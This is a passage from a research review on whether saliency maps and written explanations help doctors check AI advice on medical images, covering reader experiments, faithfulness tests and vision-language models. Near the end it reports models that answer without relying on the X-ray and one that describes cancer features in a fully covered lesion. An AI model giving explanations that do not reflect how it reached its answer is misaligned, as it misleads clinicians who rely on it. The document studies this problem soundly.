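A fairer comparison would use the same mix of right and wrong advice in every condition. If 70% of the matching cases had right advice, the combination's gain over no explanation would be 0.7 × 5.2 + 0.3 × 3.3 = 4.6 points. Its gain would be about 5.0 points over text and 2.5 over maps. These are rough recalculations from published averages, and it is unclear whether the smaller gains would still be statistically significant. The combination appears to have helped in these cases, but by less than the published figures indicate, with its advantage over maps nearly halved.

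Another problem is that Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons. They tested all six pairs of the four conditions in each of the four situations and in the two pooled groups, for 36 tests in all. If explanations had no effect, about two of these tests would still come out significant at the 5% level by chance. In an appendix, the researchers apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of tests grows.

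After the correction, the combination still beats both text alone and no explanation in the matching cases, but its advantage over maps alone is significant only at the 10% level. Neither the 10.1-point drop for misleading text nor the harm from mismatched explanations is still significant. The corrected results do not include the comparison for all wrong advice, so the finding that text causes over-reliance relies on uncorrected tests.

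There is still evidence of harm. In the full statistical model, which doesn't divide the radiologists' ratings into halves, the effect of explanation correctness depended significantly on whether the advice was right, both for maps and for the combination. The researchers also registered their main questions before collecting the data, which makes it less likely that they went looking for a pattern. But only 24 X-rays had wrong advice, so the figure for misleading text is imprecise. If the division was roughly even, it comes from about a dozen images.

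The more serious problem is that, in practice, a hospital cannot show explanations only when their correctness matches that of the advice. It would need to know whether the advice was right, and then it would not need a reviewer. Doctors would see both matching and mismatched explanations, so the best guide to the effect is the overall comparison, in which the combination of text and saliency maps made no significant difference.

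Better explanations would not necessarily solve the problem. If the generator described every opacity accurately, its explanations would be more convincing when the AI was right, but also more misleading when it was wrong. Reviewers need explanations that get visibly worse when the AI's advice is wrong. The maps in this experiment did so to some extent, perhaps because a network that mistakes one thing for another sometimes responds to an irrelevant part of the image. Text that the generator fits to a label chosen in advance is less likely to reveal the mistake.

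### Participants preferred the text

At the end, participants ranked the four systems:

| System | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Map and text | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

The combination received slightly more first-place rankings than text alone, but more participants disliked it. Some complained that the map and the text indicated opposite lungs. Others had seen maps that highlighted areas outside the lungs.

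These complaints may be related to the benefit. A map that highlights the wrong lung is annoying, but it gives a participant who has just read a plausible sentence about pneumonia a reason to look again. The experiment did not test this idea directly, but the idea would explain why people who disliked the maps still accepted fewer mistakes when a map accompanied the text.

Participants also thought the system with text was more accurate than the one with maps, by 17% on average, although the two were equally accurate. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other kinds of explanation. They also accepted more of the AI's mistakes when they had text.

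Liking and usefulness were less at odds on individual cases. Participants rated how much each explanation had helped them decide, and they gave higher ratings when their answers were right than when they were wrong. Text again scored highest, but it averaged only 3.8 out of 7.

Explanations also took time to read. Participants needed 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Kayser finds it promising that the combination took about as long as text alone. But it took about 7 seconds (20%) longer than no explanation and did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Participants did not spend longer on cases with poor explanations, so if a poor map made them suspicious, they did not examine the X-ray for noticeably longer.

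### How the AI's error rate changes the balance

The overall result depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of cases with right advice, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = p \times \text{accuracy when the AI is right} + (1-p) \times \text{accuracy when the AI is wrong}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an explanation raises reviewers' accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in 70% of cases, the net effect is 0.70 × 2 − 0.30 × 6 = −0.4 points, so the explanation is slightly harmful. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, the net effect is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 6 = +1.6 points, so the same explanation is helpful.

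In 1,000 cases at the higher rate, reviewers would give 19 more correct answers when the AI was right and catch 3 fewer of its 50 mistakes. Overall accuracy would rise, but the change would be harmful on balance if, for example, the 19 answers concerned minor findings and the 3 mistakes were missed cancers.

We can also apply the formula, with some caution, to the actual results. Compared with no explanation, text raised accuracy by 0.7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.3 when the AI was wrong. These effects would cancel out if the AI were right 90% of the time, and text would raise overall accuracy if the AI were right more often. Text plus saliency maps lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 1.0 when the AI was wrong, so its overall effect would be worse with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the combination would lower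 overall accuracy by about 1.4 points.

Neither projection is a forecast, because the differences for right advice are small enough to be chance and the calculation assumes that reviewers behave the same way whatever the AI's accuracy. People who rarely see an AI make a mistake may well check it less carefully. But the projections do show that choosing 70% gave over-reliance much more weight, and the rejection of good advice less weight, than they would have with a very accurate system.

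### How far the result might carry over

The task was simpler than hospital work. Participants sat at their own computers and judged one suggested finding from a single view, without the patient's earlier X-rays. A radiologist normally has to find everything that matters in the image, including what the AI missed. The experiment included only findings the AI had reported, so it cannot show whether explanations distract doctors from the rest of the X-ray.

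The experiment also lasted only about an hour. Doctors who use a system for months might learn to ignore its maps, learn to recognize bad ones, or tire of checking. In early trials of the experiment, participants agreed with the AI more and more as the session went on, which the researchers attributed mainly to fatigue. So they introduced the bonus for accuracy, which hospitals do not usually offer, and the effect disappeared.

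Specialists might respond differently. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which experienced physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than lay people did. Saliency maps may also help radiologists more than they helped the non-specialists here, who saw no overall gain from maps alone. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which the maps raised radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions by 4.7 points.

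The AI was weak by 2026 standards. Its AUC was 0.75, meaning that, given one X-ray with a finding and one without, it would score the first higher about 75% of the time. Kayser's thesis also describes a newer model that gives its reason before its answer. Training it to write reasons raised its AUC for pneumonia from 0.785 to 0.839 on a large external collection of X-rays. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but more fluent text might make the remaining ones harder for doctors to spot. Reasons written before the answer might reveal more than reasons written to support it, but the experiment with doctors did not test this.

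There seems to be no direct replication. In the closest later study, a survey by Wagner and Schlippe, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. This suggests the same danger, but the figure pools all the formats tested, so it cannot show whether adding a map to text helps people catch mistakes. A replication would need a current model, many more than 24 wrong suggestions, and some specialist radiologists. It should also include a batch without AI advice, since participants in the original experiment scored lower than the AI they were checking.

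## What do other experiments in medical imaging find?

The effect of saliency maps on doctors' decisions varied across other experiments. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were more accurate with the maps, while neurosurgeons grading brain tumours did about as well with AI advice alone. Clinicians assessing breast cancer did worse as the explanations became more detailed. Most of these experiments varied the visual explanation but not the text, so they show what a map adds to AI advice, but not to a written explanation.

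### Neurosurgeons rarely changed their minds after seeing a map

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on MRI scans. The doctors had to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, from grade II or III tumours. Pathologists had confirmed each tumour's grade, so the correct answers were more reliable than a vote among radiologists.

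For each of 25 scans, the doctor first gave a grade alone, then saw the AI's grade, and finally saw a saliency map. The doctor could change the answer after seeing the AI's grade and again after seeing the map. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans. The doctors' accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 88.5% with the AI's grade and the map, and nearly all of the rise came from the grade. That gain was statistically significant, but the map's extra 0.8 points could be chance (p = 0.35).

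Jin and colleagues also published the number of decisions in which the doctor, the AI, both or neither was right. From these counts, it is possible to work out the doctors' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice:

| Decisions | Doctor alone | With AI advice | With advice and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670) | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| AI wrong (89) | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

The AI's advice helped doctors when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the map hardly changed either effect. When the AI was wrong, its advice led doctors to abandon eight correct answers, and adding the map recovered a net of only one.

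After seeing the map, doctors changed only 13 of 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. Ud Din and colleagues point out that 31% of these changes were incorrect, but that percentage represents just four decisions.

The map may have had little effect partly because it came last. Before seeing it, each doctor had graded the scan and reconsidered the grade in light of the AI's advice. People are probably reluctant to reconsider an answer they have just confirmed, so a map shown together with the advice might have had more influence, for better or worse.

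The map also did not address what the doctors were unsure about, which was the tumour's grade. Neurosurgeons can usually see where a tumour is. According to Jin and colleagues, the result occurred because the maps did not give explicit reasons or describe clinical features that could help doctors recognise a wrong prediction. An unfaithful map is a less likely explanation, because the researchers had compared 16 methods and chosen SmoothGrad as the most faithful to their model.

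The doctors' ratings of the maps were also an uncertain guide to whether the AI was right. They rated how closely each highlighted area matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. The map for one correct prediction averaged only 3.1, while the map for one incorrect prediction averaged 6.7. However, the researchers doubted the reference grade for the scan with the incorrect prediction, so the AI may have been right about it. The AI made only three mistakes in the experiment, so one doubtful case could noticeably change the figures for wrong advice.

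Many of the doctors were not very interested in the maps. Before showing each map, the researchers asked whether the doctor wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. They were more likely to say yes when they disagreed with the AI.

The result seems to extend beyond brain scans. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Natali and colleagues (2023) in which 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate with the AI's predictions and saliency maps than with the predictions alone.

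### The emergency department study did not test explanations

Ud Din and colleagues misreport a study in two emergency departments, which they give special weight because it took place during real patient care. They write that 45 emergency physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses, which would be important evidence against saliency maps if the study had found it.

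*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes an opinion survey. During the first wave of the pandemic, the researchers added an AI system to the software that doctors used to view chest X-rays. They asked 24 senior physicians and 21 residents up to three short questions about individual X-rays. They did not compare the doctors' diagnoses with and without the AI, or check whether the diagnoses were right.

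The doctors gave answers about 202 X-rays and said that the AI had contributed to their decisions in 41 of them (20%). In six of these, it had contributed to the final diagnosis. More often, it had influenced the treatment plan, the choice of tests or how long the patient stayed in the department. Some doctors ordered a COVID-19 test because of the AI, and some of those tests came back positive. The doctors reported these effects themselves, and answering was voluntary, but their answers suggest that the AI had a modest effect.

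The coloured overlay was the AI advice itself, not an explanation of it. Its colours showed the probability of pneumonia that the system estimated at each point of the X-ray. No doctor in the study received the advice without the colours, so Carlile and colleagues could not have isolated the effect of an explanation.

The study therefore fits neither group, although the review counts it among the four that found no effect on decisions. The review mentions another test with real patients, by Liu and colleagues (2025), in which an AI system with explanations improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries across three centres. The review does not say whether the doctors in the comparison had the same AI without explanations.

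### Radiologists raised fewer false alarms with heatmaps

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed any lung lesions, which are often small and easy to overlook. Seven of the X-rays showed a lesion.

The researchers randomly assigned 113 radiologists to two groups. Both groups saw a score from the AI, and one group also saw a heatmap explaining the score. Each radiologist gave 50 answers, for a total of 5,650. This design is stronger than showing the same doctor the same scan several times, because nobody in the heatmap group got a second look at a scan.

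The radiologists' balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap. Balanced accuracy is the average of their accuracy on X-rays with a lesion and their accuracy on X-rays without one. The 4.7-point gain mentioned earlier was statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 8.3 points, so the true gain could be quite small.

Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain in balanced accuracy must have come from the X-rays without a lesion. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lesions found and the share of clear X-rays correctly identified as clear. With the score alone, it was 79.1%, so the second share must have been 2 × 79.1 − 90.4 = 67.8%. The same calculation gives 77.2% with heatmaps. Out of 43 clear X-rays, the average radiologist would have raised about 14 false alarms with the score alone and about 10 with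 the heatmap.

In a hospital, this would mean that fewer patients have unnecessary follow-up scans, but not that doctors would find more lesions. That would benefit patients, but it wouldn't protect them when an AI system misses a cancer.

Senoner and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help radiologists both by persuading them to follow correct advice and by helping them to overrule wrong advice. The first effect seems to have been more important. The AI on its own found five of the seven lesions, and its balanced accuracy of 82.2% implies that it correctly cleared 40 of the 43 other X-rays and raised three false alarms. The radiologists with heatmaps raised about four fewer false alarms than those without. Rejecting all three of the AI's false alarms would not account for the whole difference, so they must also have reported fewer lesions on X-rays that the AI had correctly cleared.

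The radiologists were good at catching the lesions that the AI missed. On average, they found 6.3 of the seven lesions, although the AI had flagged only five, so they must have found at least 1.3 of the two missed lesions, or about two-thirds, with or without a heatmap. But they also raised many false alarms. Counting all 50 X-rays equally, they were right about 71% of the time with the score alone and 79% with the heatmap, while the AI was right 90% of the time.

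The heatmap may have been more useful here than it would be elsewhere because of how the AI gave its advice. The score ran from 0 to 100, and the radiologists had to remember that anything below 90 meant a suspected lesion. They knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often. A score of 93 alone is not very reassuring, but a heatmap might show a radiologist that the AI had found no particular area suspicious. A plain statement such as "no lesion suspected" might have achieved some of the same gain without a heatmap.

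Still, the result is plausible, because the radiologists were searching a large image for something small, and a map can direct attention to the right place. The researchers found an even larger gain of 7.7 points when factory workers used heatmaps to look for defects in circuit boards.

### Do explanations make over-reliance worse?

The clearest report of harm comes from a breast cancer experiment by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025). According to a summary by Ud Din and colleagues, 28 clinicians received AI advice in increasing detail, with additions that included confidence scores, then a map of the tumour's location, and then a more elaborate map with confidence information. The clinicians diagnosed less accurately with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the AI. They also found the detailed versions harder to understand, but did not trust the AI any less.

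Accuracy may have fallen because the detail overloaded the clinicians or because the maps misdirected them. The summary does not report accuracy separately for cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong, and in one place it describes the fall as one in "diagnostic agreement" instead of accuracy. If the clinicians were agreeing less with an AI that was usually right, the problem would be under-reliance rather than over-reliance.

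Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) looked specifically at wrong advice in a larger experiment on mammograms, collecting 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists. According to Ud Din and colleagues, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced the radiologists' over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. This does not show that the explanations made over-reliance worse.

The review left the experiment out of its main count because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. Hand-made explanations still show how people respond to a particular format, and they let researchers control the quality.

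Another experiment compared two formats of explanation, using explanations made by radiologists. In 2022, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. They first looked at the X-ray, then saw the suggested findings and diagnosis with an explanation, and could accept, edit or reject the advice. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

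Each physician saw explanations in only one of two formats. One was a box drawn around the relevant part of the X-ray. The other was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, shown next to the patient's with a note that the AI had found them similar.

| Advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians' decisions were clearly better with boxes, by 7.5 points. When it was wrong, their decisions were 2.5 points worse with boxes, but this difference could easily be chance. Three-quarters of the advice was right, so the net gain from boxes was 0.75 × 7.5 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 5.0 points.

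The researchers also found that physicians brought their diagnosis into line with the advice faster when it came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. They call this "simple trust" and describe it as reliance without verification. The faster agreement with wrong advice suggests that some physicians treated the box as a reason to believe the AI instead of as a place to check, though boxes may well also save time by showing doctors where to look.

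In the experiment in the bottom row, physicians reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. The experiment had no group without an explanation and no group without AI, so this result doesn't establish that the explanations caused severe over-reliance. Some of the physicians might have got these cases wrong anyway, because the X-rays included known difficulties and physicians had to supply their own diagnosis whenever they rejected the advice.

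For the same reason, the box's 7.5-point advantage when the advice was right may partly reflect a weakness of the typical X-ray. A physician who notices that a patient's pneumonia looks different from the typical example could reject a correct diagnosis. The experiment shows that a box was better than a typical X-ray, but not that it was better than no explanation.

The format changed the physicians' decisions, but they did not rate the advice as significantly more useful with one format than with the other.

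### How the written reason is organised

Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) compared how different forms of written explanation from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, affected radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news summary of the experiment, the radiologists performed best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when it gave a differential diagnosis, which lists the diseases that could account for the findings.

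This is surprising, because doctors use differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one disease too early. But a list of possibilities can make a wrong suggestion look reasonable, as in the bleeding example from the experiment by Kayser and colleagues. Step-by-step reasoning may give a doctor more to check, since a false observation early on undermines the steps that follow. This experiment tested only text, so it doesn't show whether adding a saliency map would have helped.

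Doctors do not necessarily compare a written reason closely with their own. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the AI named features of a skin lesion as reasons for its diagnosis. The researchers measured how far these features overlapped with the ones the clinicians had chosen themselves. In cases where the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust increased only slightly with the overlap. The correlation was 0.087, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A clinician could apparently trust the AI nearly as much when it gave different reasons for the same diagnosis.

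That is understandable in a busy clinic, where agreement on the diagnosis is what matters for the patient. But different reasons for the same diagnosis can be a warning sign. If the AI identified a melanoma from features the dermatologist cannot see, it may be relying on something that will lead to a wrong diagnosis for the next patient.

Explanations that name medical features and connect them to the image look more promising in prostate MRI. Ud Din and colleagues compare two small studies with radiologists. In one, ten radiologists were no better at detecting lesions with ordinary saliency maps. In the other, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately with an interactive system whose explanations referred to clinically meaningful features. But the studies differed in the task as well as the explanation, since the first measured lesion detection and the second measured scoring accuracy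 on PI-RADS, a standard scale for the likelihood of significant prostate cancer.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many respects that no single factor can account for their results:

| Experiment | Readers | Cases with wrong advice | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues, chest X-rays | 85 non-specialists | 24 of 80 | Map against no explanation | −1.6 points, not significant |
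| Jin and colleagues, brain MRI | 35 neurosurgeons | 3 of 25 | Map against no explanation | +0.8 points, not significant |
| Senoner and colleagues, lung lesions | 113 radiologists | 5 of 50 | Map against no explanation | +4.7 points (balanced accuracy) |
| US physicians, chest X-rays | 132 radiologists and 88 others | 2 of 8 | Box against typical X-ray | +5.0 points (calculated) |

The most important difference between the experiments is probably the doctor's task. A saliency map can help a radiologist find a small lesion because the hard part is knowing where to look. Grading a brain tumour is different because its location is usually obvious. Identifying a disease on a chest X-ray involves both finding and interpreting an abnormality.

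Interviews in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* support this distinction. TNM staging describes how far a cancer has spread, based on the tumour, the lymph nodes and any distant growths. One type of explanation helped users check individual lesions and find local mistakes, but did not let them assess how the AI had turned those lesions into a stage, which can be wrong even when every lesion is identified correctly.

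The reader's expertise also matters, but it doesn't guarantee that heatmaps will help. A radiologist can tell whether a highlighted spot is a lesion or a blood vessel crossing a rib, which may be why the specialists gained from heatmaps while the students and junior doctors in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues did not. But the neurosurgeons, who are also specialists, gained almost nothing.

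In the experiment with 220 physicians, the advantage of boxes also depended on the AI's reported confidence. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes only if the reported confidence was high, whereas radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so the low-confidence cases were not systematically harder. Perhaps non-radiologists needed to see high confidence before they would act on a box, while radiologists used the box to check less confident advice. But the statistical evidence for this pattern is fairly weak, and the researchers also drew the boxes less precisely when confidence was low.

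The map's design can also affect the result. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment by Famiglini and colleagues (2024) in which 16 clinicians were more accurate with maps based on lower-level features and traditional colours than with maps based on higher-level features. Standard Grad-CAM uses higher-level features, so other types of map may help even if Grad-CAM does not.

Some apparent benefits may come from the choice of comparison. Ud Din and colleagues mention two before-and-after studies that reported better accuracy, one with nine clinicians and one with four. In this design, the gain could come from the AI's advice or from a second look at the scan.

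Researchers could separate these effects by giving one group a second look with no AI and another a second look with unexplained advice. Jin and colleagues at least recorded the doctors' answers after the unexplained advice. If they had recorded answers only at the start and the end, the map would have appeared to contribute to a gain of 6 points.

Finally, researchers can make an explanation look safer than it is by leaving wrong advice out of the test. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the participants saw only cases with correct advice. An explanation that persuaded doctors to accept all advice would raise accuracy to 100% in such a test. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired performance.

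Including a few mistakes is better, but it gives only a rough estimate of over-reliance. In the neurosurgery experiment, all 89 decisions about wrong advice concerned the same three scans, so recruiting more neurosurgeons would not show how doctors respond to the AI's other mistakes.

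## Do the map and the text show how an imaging model reached its answer?

A doctor cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to the model, but researchers can partly test this by altering the model or the image. If they scramble what the model has learned, a faithful saliency map should change. If they hide the region that the map marks, the model's answer should change. If they remove the image, the text should stop describing findings.

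Grad-CAM maps change when researchers randomize the model's weights, but they locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. How sensible a map looks is also a poor guide to whether the AI is right. The evidence on text is more troubling, because some recent models answer questions about X-rays, and even describe diseases, without depending on the part of the image that shows the disease.

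### Scrambling the model

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains a network's output should change when random numbers replace those weights. They randomised networks layer by layer, starting from the output end, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not generalise from, and compared their maps with those of properly trained networks.

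Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a related method that produces finely detailed maps, did not. Its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without any training. An X-ray is full of outlines, such as the ribs, heart and diaphragm, so such a map could look anatomically sensible whatever the network had learned.

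Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated the weight test on chest X-rays with eight methods. A method passed if its map from the random network resembled the original map no more than the maps of two different X-rays resembled each other. Five methods failed on a pneumothorax data set and two failed on a pneumonia data set. Grad-CAM passed on both, but so did Guided Backpropagation.

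That contradiction probably comes from the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. A method that passed on photographs could therefore fail on X-rays, so a developer would have to repeat the test with the actual model and kind of image.

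Passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, not that the highlighted region mattered to the answer.

### Hiding what the map marks

Researchers test whether a highlighted region mattered to the model's answer by removing it. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* with a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They divided each scan into patches and removed them from most to least highlighted, 5% at a time, recording the model's confidence at each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so its average across all steps should be low. As a control, they also removed patches in random order.

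The result depended heavily on how a patch was removed, such as by painting it black or by making the model skip it during its calculation.

| Order of removal | Average confidence, patches painted black | Average confidence, patches skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

Using the Grad-CAM map to choose which patches to black out was hardly better than choosing them at random. The black was darker than anything in the real scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think such unfamiliar patches disrupted the model's output wherever they were. When the model skipped the patches instead, Grad-CAM was clearly better than chance.

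Grad-CAM did better on the faithfulness test than HiResCAM, a variant that its developers designed to be more faithful. In the published example of a malignant tumour, HiResCAM's map was the more focused of the two, so a doctor choosing by eye would probably have picked the less faithful map. The ranking could change with a better model, since this one classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

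### Do maps find what radiologists find?

Faithfulness tests do not measure whether the highlighted region is medically relevant. To test this, another group of researchers compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the findings as a reference, and three others marked them independently to provide a human score. The researchers measured how much each map overlapped with the reference outline and recorded a "hit" if the map's brightest point fell inside it.

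Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap was on average 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower and its hit rate 65.9% lower. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected of a method that works on a coarse grid. For atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), its overlap was better than the radiologists', perhaps because radiologists also disagree about where a hazy area ends.

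The poor result for lung lesions is compatible with the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which heatmaps reduced radiologists' false alarms but did not help them find more lesions.

The network in the comparison recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. The researchers could not tell whether the network was using something else that tends to accompany devices, or was using the device while the map highlighted the wrong place.

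A reviewer is in a worse position because they have only one X-ray. Suppose the AI suggests a pneumothorax and the map highlights a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air around the lung. If the map is faithful, the model may be detecting the treatment, and its advice would be of little use for an untreated patient. But if the map is wrong, the model may have responded to the air itself, and the advice may be sound. The reviewer can't tell from the map which is true, because it looks the same in both cases.

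### Are the AI's mistakes visible in its maps?

Reviewers could still use maps to catch mistakes if wrong advice usually came with odd-looking maps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this idea on a large scale in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). They trained two image networks on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the network and the place, 47% to 66% of the findings the networks reported were false, so there were many mistakes to detect.

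For each reported finding, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the map's total weight by its share of the image area. If the chest filled 60% of the image and contained 90% of the weight, the ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. They then calculated how often a correct finding would have a higher ratio than a false one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For comparison, they did the same with the network's confidence, measured by how far its score lay from the cut-off for reporting a finding.

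| Test site | Grad-CAM's concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 48% | 65% |
| Stanford | 49% | 61% |
| Hanoi | 62% | 69% |

These figures are for the convolutional network, the type Grad-CAM was designed for. Its maps were useless for spotting errors at the two US hospitals and somewhat useful in Hanoi, but the confidence score was better everywhere. Among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the original hospital but more likely to be right in Hanoi. Someone who learned to read the maps at one hospital could therefore be misled at the other.

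The measure checks how concentrated a map's colour is on the chest, but not whether the colour lies on an opacity, which a doctor would also check. Fewer than 3% of this network's maps were less concentrated on the chest than an evenly coloured image would be, so almost none were absurd by this standard. In the 2024 experiment by Kayser and colleagues, people seemed to notice poor maps. The new result is therefore stronger evidence against using maps as an automatic alarm than against showing them to doctors.

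Chapagai and colleagues also make a mathematical point that applies to many convolutional networks. These networks compute the score for a finding by averaging each final feature map over the image, multiplying each average by a learned weight *w*, and adding the results to a constant *b*. In the notation used earlier for Grad-CAM, the same sum can be written cell by cell:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k\right) = b^c + \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\right)$$

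The last bracket is what Grad-CAM calculates for each cell before it sets negative values to zero. These values plus the constant add up to the score. For these networks, the map is faithful in the narrow sense that it correctly divides the score among the cells. But it can't serve as an independent check on the score, because anything that raises the score, whether a real opacity or a misleading shadow, also makes the map brighter.

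### Right answers that do not depend on the X-ray

The models that write text explanations are now mostly vision-language models, which combine a language model with an image network. A language model can often guess an answer from the wording of a question. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested how much eight freely downloadable systems relied on the X-ray. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was an image classifier that ignored the question. All 2,548 questions had yes-or-no answers, and most asked whether a particular finding was present.

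One of the language models answered 55.3% of the questions correctly without any image, which was better than two of the vision-language models. On a subset in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes. One vision-language model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question.

Testing a system without the original image mainly shows what it answers by default. Given random noise or a photograph of a cat instead of an X-ray, the better vision-language models answered no or declined to answer. That is sensible, but it doesn't show what they do with a real X-ray.

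Lotfinia and colleagues therefore relied mainly on swapping images. They kept the question the same and replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was the opposite. Three vision-language models and the image classifier did respond to the image, but they kept about 40% to 52% of their originally correct answers even though the swap had made those answers wrong.

The researchers also tested whether answers depended on the region that showed the finding. In each of 452 cases, they used a black rectangle to cover the box a radiologist had drawn around the finding. An X-ray with several boxes counted as several cases. Because a black rectangle might itself confuse the system, they also covered an equal area elsewhere for comparison, usually the same position on the other side of the chest.

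| System | Correct answers that changed when the finding was covered | Correct answers that changed when another area was covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Image classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |

The masking figures can't establish that at least two-thirds of the correct answers had nothing to do with the finding. Two radiologists who read 100 of the same cases changed only 38.4% and 13.3% of their own correct answers when a rectangle covered the box. Radiologists can often infer a finding from signs outside the box. Many of the boxes were also poor. Of 120 that two radiologists checked, one judged that only 58 covered the finding's main location, and the other only 47. The swaps are better evidence that many answers did not depend on the image.

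The radiologists were also more accurate. On 200 cases, half of which had the finding, they scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

A system's confidence did not show which answers depended on the marked region. All four systems in the table were on average less confident in the correct answers that changed when the finding was covered than in those that stayed the same. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the averages were 82.3% and 93.5%. One likely reason is that less certain answers are easier to change. Another is that the researchers measured confidence only as the probability the system gives to "yes" or "no", which expectations about a common finding can raise as easily as an opacity can.

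Lotfinia and colleagues tested short answers, not text explanations. But if a model gives the same answer when the X-ray no longer supports it, an explanation that attributes the answer to something in the X-ray probably doesn't describe how the model reached it.

### Describing what is not there

A model's text explanation can describe features that are not visible in the image. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the diseased area in 200 skin photographs and asked MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, for a diagnosis. The model should have declined, but in 88% of cases it gave a diagnosis, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. In one published example, the lesion was completely covered, and the model still explained its diagnosis with the typical features of that cancer.

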